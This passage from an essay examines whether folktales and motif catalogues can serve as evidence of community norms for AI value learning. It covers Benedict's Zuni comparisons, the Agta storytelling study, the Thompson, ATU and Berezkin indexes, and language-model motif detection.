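Frazier and colleagues wrote that the strip represents Western, and specifically American, values, and that developers could align a system with another society if they found a similar collection of stories from it. Peng and colleagues added in 2020 that culture is "not monolithic" even within the United States, so the strip is only one possible source of norms there. Al Nahian and colleagues admitted that suitable collections "are not particularly common".

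*Goofus and Gallant* is useful because every act has a consistent label and the magazine is still publishing. Probably no large traditional corpus meets these conditions. Frazier and colleagues mention Aesop's fables as stories meant to teach norms, and many printed fables end with a moral, but it applies to the whole plot rather than to each act. In *The Fox and the Crow*, a fox flatters a crow into singing and gets the cheese that falls from its beak. The usual moral is not to trust flatterers, which leaves open whether the fox did wrong. A program that labelled acts by which character ended up better off would classify flattery as good behaviour.

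The closest traditional equivalent is probably ATU 480, *The Kind and the Unkind Girls*. In the Grimms' version, a hard-working girl keeps house for an old woman and comes home covered in gold, while her lazy stepsister shirks the same chores and comes home covered in pitch. A program could label each act good or bad according to which girl performs it. But this single plot covers little beyond diligence and courtesy, and because people tell versions of it in many countries, it would reveal little about how those countries' norms differ. Its view that a good girl spends her day on housework is also rather dated.

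Members of a community could supply the missing labels by marking each act in their tales as acceptable or not. This might work well, but the norms would then come from the members' answers, which a researcher could also get with a questionnaire and no tales. The tales would still be useful for suggesting situations that an outsider would not think to ask about.

### What replaced it

After these two experiments, researchers soon moved to larger collections of judgements. Delphi, a 2021 system, learned from several datasets, including one with 292,000 annotated everyday situations. Much of this material came from Reddit and similar forums, so it reflected the views of the people who post there. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) introduced 25 text adventure games with moral annotations for testing agents, and found that a language model with some ethical training could steer an agent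 toward better conduct without making it play worse. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used the same games but removed harmful actions from the agent's options.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, replaced the single verdict with separate classifiers for killing, stealing, deception and other kinds of conduct. Their method also works on an agent that has already finished training:

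probability of an action = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifiers' probability

As in 2019, the researchers discarded training examples on which the crowd workers disagreed. Users of the agent can set α between 0 and 1. In ten text games, on a scale where an agent acting at random scores 100, the unsteered agent scored 162 for killing. Using the classifiers alone (α = 1) lowered this to 50, but it also reduced the agent's game points from 29.7 to 11.9, about what random play earns.

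A user can ask a current language model about another culture by naming the society, without retraining the model. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested this approach by comparing four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with a survey of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models put the differences between societies at less than half their real size. Their estimates of which societies were stricter about a given act correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33 on average. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. So a model that predicts American norms better than Americans do can still be poor at comparing one community with another, which is what matters most here. *Cultural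 Compass* (2026) likewise calls detecting norm violations in conversation across cultures an open challenge.

In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 610 statements of norms from 124 countries and regions into short scenarios in which a person is about to act, follows the norm, or breaks it. They then trained a smaller model to state in words the norm behind each scenario. A second model uses that statement when it answers a user. Its answers reflected the right norm 77 percent of the time with the statement and 52 percent without it. But on 50 cases that people scored, an untrained version of the norm-writing model did slightly better than the trained one after seeing three examples.

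This design addresses a difficulty that the comic strip avoided. A model that can state the rule from a story in which somebody breaks it would not have to treat Jackal as a role model. But Zhang and colleagues wrote their scenarios from norms they already had, so they always had the correct answer for training. With a folktale, the researcher is still trying to find the norm.

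## Zuni and Agta tales compared with how people lived

An anthropologist who lives with a community can compare its tales with what people do. Ruth Benedict did this for the Zuni, a Pueblo people of the American Southwest, and found that characters in the tales often did things that, as far as she could tell, no Zuni would do. Eighty years later, a team from University College London studied the Agta, who live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering in the Philippines, and concluded that Agta tales spread the cooperative norms the Agta depend on.

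### Eight wives in the tales, one at home

Benedict took her doctorate under Franz Boas, the leading American anthropologist of the time. According to Vassar, she did fieldwork with the Zuni and with the Cochiti, another Pueblo people. Benedict's *Introduction* opens *Zuni Mythology* (1935), a collection that includes tales of the people's emergence, of the divine twins (the Ahaiyute) and of courtship. Bascom quotes it at length, and a newspaper report on the new book, *Show Story Telling Is Real Art With Zuni Indian*, adds some details. Her comparisons included these:

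| In the tales | In Zuni life, according to Benedict | Her explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A hero marries eight maidens | Marriage was strictly monogamous | Exaggeration and daydream |
| Parents abandon a child at birth | The practice was alien to the Zuni | Compensation |
| Someone with a grievance summons the Apache to kill him | Suicide was unknown and violence taboo | A daydream of resentment |
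| A grudge ends in the offender's death | Grudges led to malicious talk, and nobody remembered a homicide | Compensation |
| People enter houses through the roof and use stone knives | Doors had been common since 1888, and stone knives survived only in ritual | Cultural lag |
| Heroes hunt and hardly ever herd sheep | Men herded sheep and seldom hunted | Cultural lag |
| A wife and her husband's mistress fight with their fists while he stays out of it | The same | None needed |

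British folklorists of the late nineteenth century had a standard explanation for mismatches between a people's tales and how they lived. To explain an apparently irrational custom, Andrew Lang advised looking for a country where people did something similar and it still made sense. The custom, or an odd episode in a nursery tale, could then be explained as a survival from an age when everybody lived that way. On this view, Zuni heroes have eight wives because Zuni ancestors had several.

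Benedict rejected the idea that polygamy in Zuni tales is a survival from an earlier way of life. She doubted that any folklore preserved conditions as remote as those before Pueblo culture took shape. She also noted that most of native North America allowed a man several wives, but storytellers there made much less of polygamy than storytellers among the Pueblos, who forbade it. A survival theory doesn't easily explain this difference. If the theme is a fantasy, like the hero's killing a buck every day, it should appeal most to people who can't have several wives. Benedict compared it to the seven-league boots of European tales.

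This is the strongest argument Bascom quotes from Benedict, because the facts could have turned out otherwise. It resembles Opler's comparison of Apache peoples with and without mother-in-law avoidance, and it has a similar weakness. Pueblo peoples share many of their tales, so several pueblos with the same theme may count as only one case. Benedict also admitted it was hard to prove how much of the polygamy theme was compensation.

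Benedict had found the same theme at Cochiti, but in *Novelistic Tales*, a chapter of her *Tales of the Cochiti Indians* (1931), she noted that people there seemed less comfortable with it. In several tales the hero marries only the elder of two sisters, the younger one steals him, and the elder turns into a snake. In a more realistic tale, a wife catches her husband with another woman, throws stones at her and rips off her clothes. A learner given the whole collection might infer that ordinary people were supposed to be monogamous, provided it discounted the hero tales. But it would need a reason to discount them, and Benedict called her own division between hero tales and the rest arbitrary.

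She did accept that tales could lag behind custom by a few decades. In *Discussion*, another chapter of the Cochiti book, she argued that outdated customs persist mainly in folklore that has become "formal and stereotyped", as in Europe, whereas people who still make up tales take their themes from daily life. The roof hatches don't fit this argument very well. By 1935 she thought they had become conventional features of a less troubled, ideal age, much as a modern children's author still gives a princess a castle. A learner with undated texts could not tell a custom that ended forty years ago from one that never existed.

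### Grievances and abandoned children

Benedict thought the violent tales let people enjoy a grievance. A character who wants both to die and to take revenge sends for the Apache, who kill him as they attack his unsuspecting neighbours. He becomes a martyr, and no Zuni has to commit any violence. She thought the most popular theme was the triumph of the despised, as when a poor orphan boy wins at hunting, racing, gambling and courtship.

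She also explained the tales of abandoned children as compensation, and the Cochiti versions suggest they might satisfy the wishes of people who have felt slighted by a parent. In one, people moving south leave two girls behind. A sacred ear of corn guides the elder girl to the town where her parents are visiting. When they ask her in, she stands at the foot of the ladder and refuses: "You have considered us sweepings and with the sweepings we will remain."

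But tales like this hardly misrepresent the community's norms. In another Cochiti tale, a mother will not stop making baskets to nurse her baby, so its little sister carries it off to a "drowning place" and the mother loses them both. A learner that paid attention to how these stories end would correctly conclude that parents must look after their children. It would go wrong only if it used the number of abandoned children in the tales to estimate the number in life. Quixote would make this kind of mistake because its reward rises with the frequency of an event. Plural marriage is harder to interpret because the hero receives his wives as a prize.

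Benedict's account of Zuni life is also open to doubt. She wrote that suicide was "inconceivable to the Zuni mind", a very strong claim for someone who, according to the newspaper report, had spent two summers there. Other anthropologists later criticised her picture of the Pueblo peoples as calm and restrained. If the Zuni had described themselves to her as they wished to be, some of the mismatches she found would be between the tales and an ideal rather than between the tales and how people lived, and the tales might reflect people's anger more accurately. At Cochiti, where tales describe a deserted wife ending her human life by becoming a snake, Benedict heard gossip about real women who had died after losing their husbands' affection.

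### The teller's point of view

Who was to blame in a Zuni tale could depend on who told it. The newspaper report describes two versions of a story about a deserted husband. A woman's version dwells on the wife's grievance that her husband did not compliment her cooking, and it details her revenge. The men's version leaves all this out and begins with the husband proposing to bring calamity on the whole pueblo because his wife has been unfaithful. A program that read only one version would learn either that husbands should praise their wives' cooking or that wives should be faithful, though the Zuni may well have believed both.

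Counting versions of a tale does not always reveal a community's values. Storytellers across the Southwest told of a girl who refuses all her suitors, and they usually punished her for it. Benedict thought this punishment fit Cochiti feeling too, yet the versions told most often at Cochiti end happily. In one, an industrious girl turns down young men who offer her sashes and cloaks because she makes her own, then marries Coyote for a branch of black currants. Women often take the initiative in the collection, which may be partly because three of Benedict's principal informants were women, but Benedict thought this mostly reflected Cochiti life.

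### Boas, Malinowski and Bascom

Boas trusted tales more as evidence. In 1916 he used the myths of the Tsimshian, a people of the Pacific Northwest coast, to describe their way of life. He reasoned that the tales probably contained everything that interested the narrators, and so showed their thinking with as little European bias as possible. His student Melville Herskovits later wrote that a large body of folktales is, in a very real sense, a people's ethnography. *American Folklore Scholarship*, a history of the field, contrasts Boas, who used folklore to learn about a culture's history, with Benedict, who used it to learn about cultural patterns.

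Boas also expected that whatever was self-evident to the tellers would disappear from the tales, even if it would stand out to a foreigner. A Zuni storyteller had no reason to explain that a man has one wife. The rules people follow most automatically may therefore be the ones a learner is least likely to find in the tales.

Bronisław Malinowski, who worked in the Trobriand Islands off New Guinea, thought that myth served more to justify institutions than to explain the world or reflect daily life. He called it "a warrant, a charter, and often even a practical guide" to magic, ritual and social structure. Trobrianders told a myth just before performing the ritual it referred to, or when somebody questioned whether the ritual was valid. If he was right, a sacred myth is fairly good evidence that a norm is in force, or at least that somebody has had to defend it. Some communities treat such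 stories as a source of law.

Malinowski described only sacred myths as charters for conduct, and the Trobrianders kept these apart from their legends and fairy tales. The Zuni tale of a hero with eight wives can't be a charter for Zuni marriage, and Bascom notes that Malinowski never discussed tales that conflict with how people behave.

Even a charter myth can mislead someone who does not know the society. In a typical Trobriand origin myth, a brother and sister emerge together. Trobrianders traced descent through women, and a woman's brother, not her husband, was the guardian of her family line, so a Trobriander would consider both siblings essential to founding one. An outsider who did not know this might suspect incest.

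Outsiders may also never hear a community's charter myths. Benedict recorded the Cochiti tales in a house open to all comers, and the people of Cochiti considered it disloyal to tell certain sacred stories to whites. Her collection therefore has only fragments of the origin tale and no elaborate ritual tales. The missing stories would probably have been the best evidence for Malinowski's theory. A machine trained on published folklore would inherit such gaps without detecting them.

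In a 1954 paper, Bascom tried to reconcile different accounts of folklore. He proposed that it amuses people, justifies their institutions, educates the young and puts pressure on adults who misbehave. He also accepted Benedict's idea that tales contain daydreams, which he saw as a release from that pressure. He called this combination the "basic paradox" of folklore.

This view is weak because it fits any tale. A tale that agrees with custom can be read as teaching it, and one that conflicts with custom can be read as providing release. Bascom did suggest what a counterexample would look like when he asked whether any folklore urges people to destroy or disregard their society's institutions, though he evidently doubted that any does. The Ashanti slave who exposed his master in a story came fairly close, but he was complaining about a bad master, not about slavery.

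Bascom's better evidence that folklore enforces norms comes from how people use it. The Yoruba of West Africa have a proverb, "No matter how small the needle, a chicken cannot swallow it." A speaker can use it to defy a powerful enemy, to advise a friend to treat a weaker rival better, or to mock someone whose bullying has backfired. A learner could not find these uses in a list of proverbs, and would learn much more about the norm from a record of who said the proverb to whom, and after what behaviour.

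### Four Agta tales and a game with rice

In *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017) asked three Agta elders for stories they normally told children and each other. The elders told four stories over three nights, all about animals or other natural things.

In one tale, the male sun and the female moon fight over who should light the sky. The moon proves as strong as the sun, so they agree to take turns. In another, a seacow injures its legs and can no longer race its friend the wild pig. The pig carries it to the sea so that they can race again, one on land and one in the water. In another, a monkey leads his friends in trapping a giant in a cave full of bees and ants. They congratulate him but remind him that an eagle could still eat him. In the last tale, a winged ant thinks she is too good for other ants. Birds and other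 insects turn her away, and the ants welcome her when she comes home.

Smith and colleagues read these stories as promoting sex equality, friendship, cooperation and social equality. The readings are sensible, but the researchers already knew that hunter-gatherers were highly egalitarian. The ants welcome their winged companion with the words "you are our queen". A learner that knew nothing about the Agta could easily have concluded from this line that they had a monarchy.

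The researchers also collected 89 stories from seven forager societies and sorted them by subject. They put about 70 percent under "social behaviour", the category for stories that prescribed norms or coordinated what people expected of one another. This figure covers all seven societies, not just the Agta, and does not measure whether people followed the norms.

Smith and colleagues measured conduct with a game. They showed each of 290 adults from 18 camps photographs of up to ten camp-mates and gave them one token per photograph. Each token was worth 125 grams of rice, about one meal. For each token, players decided in private whether to keep it or whom to give it to. On average they kept 62.6 percent of their tokens. A player with ten tokens who shared equally with ten camp-mates would have kept about 9 percent.

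This evidence doesn't justify calling the Agta hypocrites. They share food extensively in everyday life, and the researchers chose rice because people valued it enough to make the decision difficult. The players also knew their camp-mates would not learn what they chose. In Bicchieri's terms, this secrecy removed much of the threat of disapproval that helps sustain a norm. The game measured how generous people were when nobody in the camp was watching, which is only part of what a sharing norm involves.

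### Storytellers and generous camps

The researchers then asked 297 people to name the best storytellers in their camp. For each camp, they calculated the average share of camp members who named any given person. This ranged from 3 to 21 percent. Camps with a higher share gave away more rice, after allowing for camp size, how closely related the members were, and which of two municipalities the camp was in:

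change in share of rice given ≈ 2.16 × change in nomination share

Both changes are in percentage points. The formula predicts a difference of 2.16 × 18, or about 39 points, between the lowest and highest camps. The 95 percent confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 0.48 to 3.83, so the difference could be anywhere from about 9 to 69 points. Archaeology's *Hunter-Gatherer Storytelling May Have Promoted Cooperation* (2017) quotes Andrea Migliano, one of the researchers, as saying they decided to make this comparison after hearing the tales, "without really expecting to find anything".

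Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are largely correlational, so good storytellers may make a camp more cooperative, or cooperative camps may tell more stories. The result remained when they accounted for how often camp-mates saw each other, using the 11 camps with that data. They suggest following camps as storytellers come and go, or telling people a story about cooperation before they play the game.

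The measure has other problems. People could name as many storytellers as they liked, and in some camps more than half named nobody. The researchers take this as a sign of real differences in skill. But people who think well of their neighbours might both praise more of them and give them more rice. The measure also tends to be higher in small camps. If everyone receives two nominations, the share is 20 percent in a camp of ten and 10 percent in a camp of twenty. The analysis adjusts for camp size, but with only 18 camps, the two are hard to separate completely.

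The researchers also found that skilled storytellers had about twice the odds of other people of being chosen as future camp-mates, while skilled fishers had 1.5 times the odds. Storytellers also received more rice in the game and had on average 0.53 more living children. Smith and colleagues argue that if storytelling were only a by-product of cooperation, people would choose camp-mates for other qualities, such as skill at finding food. The argument has some force, but people might also just like having an entertaining neighbour, as the researchers acknowledge.

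The more serious difficulty for value learning is that the study compared camps by their storytellers and did not record which tales each camp told or how often. If all 18 camps know roughly the same tales, as seems likely within one small population, a learner given the texts would make the same prediction for every camp. The texts could not then explain any of the difference the formula implies, from about 22 percent of rice given away in the camps with the fewest admired storytellers to about 61 percent in those with the most.

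### What a learner would have concluded

A learner that had only the Zuni tales and treated their heroes as models would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the Zuni admired men with many wives and settled grudges by killing. It would have concluded from the Agta tales that people should cooperate and that neither sex should dominate, which matches what anthropologists report about the Agta.

Some of this contrast comes from the kind of tale. The Agta elders offered short stories that they told to children as well as to each other, and in each one a quarrel or a danger ends with the characters on good terms. Zuni audiences liked very long tales, which narrators built from familiar incidents of courtship, jealousy and revenge. The tales also deal with different areas of conduct. People have little reason to daydream about taking turns, but a community's rules about marriage and resentment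 deny them things they want. If Benedict was right about compensation, a learner should trust tales less where obeying the rule is most frustrating, though it would first have to know what the rules were.

The two studies also compared tales with life at different levels of detail. Benedict checked whether Zuni people did the things described in their tales. Smith and colleagues summarised each Agta tale as a general principle and checked whether the Agta lived by it. The Agta tales wouldn't match Agta life by Benedict's method either, because they include events such as a giant being lured into a cave full of bees. Many Pueblo tales would match Pueblo life if they were summarised as principles, including those in which neglectful parents come to harm.

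General principles are easier to match but less informative. "Cooperation is good", like a rule against theft, is a safe guess about almost any community, and it does not specify who owes rice to whom. Zuni monogamy was much harder to guess because most of the continent allowed polygamy, and the tales suggested the wrong answer. All seven societies in the collection of 89 stories were foragers, whom the researchers describe as generally cooperative, so the collection offers no comparison with stories from people who cooperate less.

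## Motif catalogues: how tales are turned into data

Benedict lived with the people whose tales she studied, but nobody can do that for hundreds of communities. To compare so many, researchers need the tales in a form they can count. Folklorists have compiled indexes of plots and episodes since the late nineteenth century, mainly to find other versions of a tale and work out how it spread. They weren't trying to record what the tellers thought was right or wrong, and this affected which details they kept.

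### Thompson's Motif-Index

The best-known list of episodes is the *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*, which the American folklorist Stith Thompson first published in the 1930s and expanded in the 1950s. It contains 46,248 motifs and sub-motifs from more than 614 collections (Alyami and Finlayson, 2026, *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights*). Thompson gave each of 23 subjects a letter, such as A for mythology, C for taboos and S for cruelty. The numbers after the letter narrow the subject, so F820 stands for extraordinary clothing and F823.2 for glass shoes.

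Thompson defined a motif as the smallest part of a tale that could survive retelling, and he thought only unusual and striking parts could. A cruel stepmother is a motif (S31), but a stepmother who feeds the children and puts them to bed is not. Boas had expected storytellers to leave out whatever they found self-evident, and Thompson's definition also excludes much of the ordinary conduct they did mention.

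Some later indexes come closer to recording norms. Hasan El-Shamy's 2006 index of the *Arabian Nights* has about 5,000 motifs, including social rules such as C240, the taboo on eating with the left hand. In the passage that Alyami and Finlayson quote for it, a guest eats with his left hand, and his surprised host asks whether something is wrong with his right. Nobody in the passage mentions a taboo. The host's surprise is a clue, but a reader who didn't already know the rule could easily attribute it to table manners in general or to concern about the guest's health.

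### The tale-type index

The ATU index catalogues whole plots. The Finnish folklorist Antti Aarne published the first version in 1910, Thompson enlarged it twice, and the German folklorist Hans-Jörg Uther rewrote it in 2004 and updated it in 2024. Each entry has a number, a title, a plot summary with Thompson's motif codes, and references to places where collectors found the tale. Uther (2024) explains in his *Introduction to the Revised and Supplemented Edition* that he required evidence of each tale type from at least three ethnic groups or over a long period. He gives no counts of variants because the compilers of regional catalogues counted them by different rules.

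The catalogue summary of *Cinderella* (ATU 510A) leaves out what happens to the stepsisters at the end. *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs* (Arčon, Robnik-Šikonja and Tratnik, 2025) quotes the summary: a stepmother mistreats the girl [S31], birds help her with an impossible task [B450], her stepsisters cut their feet to fit the shoe [K1911.3.3.1], and the prince marries her. In Charles Perrault's French version, Cinderella then forgives her stepsisters and finds them husbands at court. In the Grimms' later editions, birds peck out the stepsisters' eyes. Both versions have the same number, so a researcher studying norms about forgiveness and revenge can't tell from it which ending a community told.

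Uther admits that a type description can't show a tale's "meanings or functions". Sacred stories also fit poorly in the index. Folklore Fellows' *Classifying folktales* lists myths, epics and legends among the narratives that don't fit the index's divisions. If Malinowski was right that myths serve as charters for institutions, the index leaves out some of the best evidence of norms.

### Berezkin's catalogue

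The Russian anthropologist Yuri Berezkin built his catalogue around peoples. For each one, he recorded which motifs appear in its published tales, whether sacred or not. The economists Michalopoulos and Xue (2019), in *Folklore*, describe the version they used:

| Feature | Figure |
|---|---|
| Peoples, usually defined by language | 958 |
| Motifs | 2,564 |
| Books and articles consulted | 6,239, in 32 languages |
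| Motifs recorded for the median people | 62 |
| Peoples sharing the median motif | 18 |
| Earliest, and usually key, publication for the median people | 1904 |

About half of the motifs concern adventures and tricks, and the rest concern the cosmos and the origins of things. The most widespread motif, in which a bride's relatives set the hero difficult tasks or try to kill him, occurs in 355 traditions. Eleven motifs occur in only two traditions, including one in which a great fire burns the oyster's shell black.

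The catalogue amounts to a large table with a row for each people and a column for each motif:

x(people, motif) = 1 if any consulted source for that people contains the motif, and 0 otherwise

Berezkin records whether a motif appears in a people's stories, but not how popular it is or how many versions exist. A motif from a story that everyone tells and one from a story that a missionary heard once both count as 1. Michalopoulos and Xue see an advantage in this, since collectors find more variants wherever they look harder. Recording only presence or absence reduces that distortion but does not remove it, because a people that collectors barely studied will also have fewer recorded motifs.

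The median people has 62 of the 2,564 motifs, so almost 98 percent of its row is zeros. These zeros are hard to interpret because some mark stories that the people never told and others mark stories that nobody wrote down. The Yeyi of Botswana have a single recorded motif, though they surely tell more than one story. Even for the median people, one extra motif of a given kind raises that kind's share of the total by about 1.6 percentage points.

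Berezkin also includes a motif only if he finds it in at least two traditions, because he wants to trace migration and contact between peoples, and a motif found in one place can't show a connection with another. But the rule can deprive a learner of useful evidence, since a story that only one community tells may be the best evidence of a norm that only that community has. The catalogue can still help distinguish communities, because a motif that two peoples share separates them from the other 956, and a people can have an unusual combination of common motifs.

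Berezkin does not infer the moral of a story, and words such as "honesty" and "courage" rarely appear in his descriptions. This keeps his opinions out of the data, but anyone studying values has to add them afterwards. Michalopoulos and Xue paid people online to read the motif descriptions and judge, for instance, whether a trickster was punished, then compared the results with present-day attitudes. Those readers saw only a sentence or two about each motif, not the tales themselves.

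### One tale in three catalogues

*The Kind and the Unkind Girls* is a useful test because its plot turns on good and bad conduct. In the Grimms' version, the girl who comes home covered in gold is a stepdaughter, and her stepmother favours the lazy girl who comes home covered in pitch. Before the stepdaughter keeps house for the old woman, she takes bread out of an oven when the loaves beg her to and shakes down some ripe apples. The three systems would code the tale roughly like this:

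| Catalogue | Record of the tale | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson | S31 (cruel stepmother), L55 (stepdaughter heroine), Q2 (kind and unkind), and codes for other details | The order of events and most of the chores |
| ATU | Type 480, with a general plot summary | This teller's wording, emphasis and comments |
| Berezkin | A 1 under motif k56 in the German row | Everything that distinguishes this version from the others |

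Thompson's code Q2 does at least record that one character is rewarded and another punished. But the Grimms' heroine earns her gold mostly by working hard, and in other versions the good girl is polite to a stranger or gentle with an animal. The label "kind" covers all of this behaviour. The tale would therefore get the same code whether a community tells it to make girls do the housework or to make them respect old people.

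Berezkin's catalogue compresses tales much more. Michalopoulos and Xue mention a study of 700 European variants of this tale, all of which come under one motif, k56, which Berezkin found in 169 traditions. They present it as a good example of how a motif brings similar themes together, which is true if the aim is to find out who tells the story. But the differences among the variants are probably the most useful part for learning what each community expects of girls.

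A motif can also group tales that have little else in common. One of Berezkin's motifs, in which a king or chief sets the hero difficult tasks, occurs in different tales across 228 traditions. In the Telugu example, from India, a ruler's daughter asks a prince for a rare flower and gems. Elsewhere the person in authority may be a sultan, a tsar or a mayor. The motif is decent evidence that the tellers knew about rulers, but weak evidence of whether they thought people should obey them.

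### Critics and defenders

Folklorists have criticised these indexes for decades. *The Concept of Motif in Folklore* (Ben-Amos, 1980) lists criticisms ranging from doubts about the practical usefulness of Thompson's scheme to doubts that motifs were worth analysing at all. The anthropologist Melville Jacobs was the harshest critic. He used his 1964 presidential address to American folklorists to mock the "so-called motif", according to the essay *Kas folklooris on üldse motiive?* (Estonian for "Does folklore have any motifs at all?").

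The American folklorist Alan Dundes thought the indexes were valuable tools but found basic faults in them. Arčon and colleagues cite his 1997 objection that both motifs and tale types overlap. People can tell the same tale about animals or humans, but Aarne sorted some types by character, so one tale could appear under two numbers. A program that counted entries would count it twice. Michalopoulos and Xue cite the same article to note that Thompson deliberately left out obscene motifs. Stories about forbidden sex can reveal a rule, as the joke about Coyote and his mother-in-law did, so the omission may have removed useful evidence.

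Uther corrected some of these faults in the tale-type index. He merged or moved duplicate types, replaced the label "obscene" with descriptions of what happens, and rewrote summaries that had centred on the male characters. He did not try to make the types exact. He considered early hopes for a system like biological classification wishful thinking, and saw a type as a flexible description that helps scholars find related texts. This is a good defence of the index as a finding aid, but it gives little support for treating its numbers as measurements.

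Coverage is also very uneven. Michalopoulos and Xue compare the Irish with the Guaraní of South America:

| Catalogue | Irish motifs | Guaraní motifs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | about 8,000 | 36 | about 222 to 1 |
| Berezkin | 268 | 82 | about 3 to 1 |

Berezkin's catalogue is much more balanced, though the Irish still have three times as many motifs. Uther concedes that his index was designed for northern European tales and remains lopsided, but he attributes this to the state of research and denies any ethnocentric intent. He recommends separate catalogues for other regions. *Type- and Motif-Indices 1980-1995* compares about seventy such catalogues published in that period. These suit local traditions better, but their different categories make regions harder to compare.

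No catalogue can correct for collectors' choices about what to record. The first European folklorists sought out illiterate peasants and others they thought modern life had hardly touched, to save old customs before they disappeared. In effect, they preferred informants whose stories might already be out of date. Elsewhere the early collectors were often missionaries, and Uther notes that many early editions reflected a foreign editor's worldview more than the tellers'.

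Later fieldwork was more careful but still involved many people. For one book of Inuit stories, Robert Cleveland told the tales, a second person recorded them, a third transcribed them, and two more translated and proofread them. Michalopoulos and Xue try to adjust for such differences using the number of publications on each people and the date of the earliest. This helps account for how much collectors recorded and when, but it can't show which stories an informant kept from a missionary.

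### Trickster animals and real ones

Motifs also depend on where people live. In *Biogeographical distributions of trickster animals*, Shibasaki, Nakadai and Nakawake (2024) took 455 records of animal tricksters from Berezkin's catalogue, sorted them into 16 kinds of animal, and compared them with 93 million records of real animals. They divided the world into 842 hexagonal cells. For each kind of animal, they then calculated:

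overlap = cells with both the trickster and the real animal / all cells with the trickster

The overlap was above 80 percent for 14 of the 16 kinds of animal. Mice and rats were the exceptions, but the cells where they appeared only in stories were surrounded by cells where real ones were recorded, and the database can't show that an animal is absent. People rarely seem to choose an animal they have never seen as their trickster, even though they tell stories about dragons.

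Some of this overlap was almost inevitable, because each cell is about the size of Ukraine, and hawks, owls, hares and spiders live on every continent except Antarctica. The result means more for animals with limited ranges, such as skunks and opossums. Results were similar with cells about the size of Austria, which makes the finding more convincing.

Thirteen of the 16 tricksters were also more tightly clustered than if they had appeared at random within the real animal's range. Neighbours may have borrowed them from one another, although uneven collecting could produce the same pattern. If neighbours did borrow them, the 958 peoples provide far fewer than 958 independent pieces of evidence.

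Berezkin puts foxes, coyotes and jackals in one category, and the researchers couldn't separate them, so the Khoekhoe Jackal is not in this study. But the results fit the suggestion that a Khoekhoe teller replaced a European fox with a local animal. Michalopoulos and Xue similarly found that peoples living nearer to earthquake zones had more motifs about earthquakes. These findings are a good sign that the catalogue contains real information about its peoples. They also give a learner another explanation to rule out, since two communities with the same norms may tell different stories because they have different animals.

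### Finding motifs automatically

Indexing by hand is slow and incomplete. For the motif "viper", El-Shamy listed 12 pages of the *Arabian Nights*, but Alyami and Finlayson found at least 175 occurrences of it or a more specific version. They selected 200 of El-Shamy's motifs and had four people mark whether individual sentences expressed them. They then trained several language models to do the same and tested them on motifs that were not in the training data.

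The best was a version of Llama 3.1, a fairly small model from 2024. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was:

F1 = 2 × 0.86 × 0.84 / (0.86 + 0.84) ≈ 0.85

It scored 0.90 when the sentence stated the motif plainly and 0.72 when it did so indirectly. Human annotators also found indirect sentences harder, and their agreement fell from 0.85 to 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This matters for norms because the motifs closest to values tend to be stated indirectly. One of El-Shamy's motifs is that what you do to others will be done to you. In the scene that illustrates it, a man whips a flying horse, and the horse later knocks out his eye with its tail. The scene contains none of the words in the motif's definition.

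The score also comes from a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. In the full set of annotated pairs, there were 2,670 positives and 55,779 negatives. At the same error rates, the model would find about 2,240 of the positives but also raise about 7,600 false alarms:

precision = 2,240 / (2,240 + 7,600) ≈ 0.23

So roughly three out of four of its finds would be wrong, and a person would still have to check them.

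Arčon and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 whole tales instead of single sentences and asked it which of 15 standard *Cinderella* motifs each tale contained. On 13 tales, its answers matched human coding 98 percent of the time, with about four disagreements in 195 judgements. *Cinderella* is an easy case because the model had presumably read a lot about it. The researchers then applied the method to 110 tales, including 33 in Slovene, but did not report a similar check on the Slovene tales.

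The results cast more doubt on the catalogue than on the model. Only three of the 15 supposedly typical motifs appeared in about two-thirds or more of the 77 tales from outside Slovenia, and most appeared in less than a third. Glass shoes were rare. Small changes in wording also changed the results, as with "clothes produced by magic" and "magic clothes". When a tale had no helpful birds, GPT-4.5 often added that a cow or a bull had helped instead, a detail that a plain "no" would have left out.

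A researcher could use this ability to record what the catalogues leave out. Given the full texts of *The Kind and the Unkind Girls*, a current model could list what each girl did, who rewarded or punished her, and whether any character commented on it. Getting the texts may be harder. Alyami and Finlayson chose the *Arabian Nights* because it was available in digital form, but many of the collections behind other indexes are old, hard to find and only on paper.

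## Folklore and present-day attitudes across 958 societies

Michalopoulos and Xue carried out the largest test of whether motifs reveal how people think today. In *Folklore*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021, they used Berezkin's catalogue to predict how much people in different countries trust one another, how willing they are to take risks, and what roles they expect women to have. They reduced each country's tales to a few numbers and compared these with large surveys to test whether countries with different tales also have different attitudes. Benedict had instead compared Zuni tales with Zuni life one custom at a time.

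### What the catalogue gets right

They began with topics that other sources already record, such as fishing. For each topic, they took a list of related words from ConceptNet, a database of how words are connected in meaning, and calculated the share of each people's motifs that mentioned any of those words. They then compared the shares with maps and with the Ethnographic Atlas, a collection of coded descriptions of more than 1,200 societies.

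| Topic of the motifs | Peoples who should mention it more | Their share of motifs | Share for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Within 100 km of an earthquake zone | 0.3% | 0.16% (all peoples) |
| Ice and cold | Average temperature below 10°C | 1.4% | about 0.7% (warmer places) |
| Fish | Live mainly by fishing | 5% | 2.3% (peoples who don't fish) |
| Trade | Within 200 km of an old trade route | 1.4% | about 0.7% (farther away) |
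| Kings and queens | Had a centralized government | 2.7% | 0% (the median society) |

The differences are all in the expected direction, but modest. How a people gets its food explains about 23 percent of the variation in motifs about herding and 9 percent in motifs about hunting.

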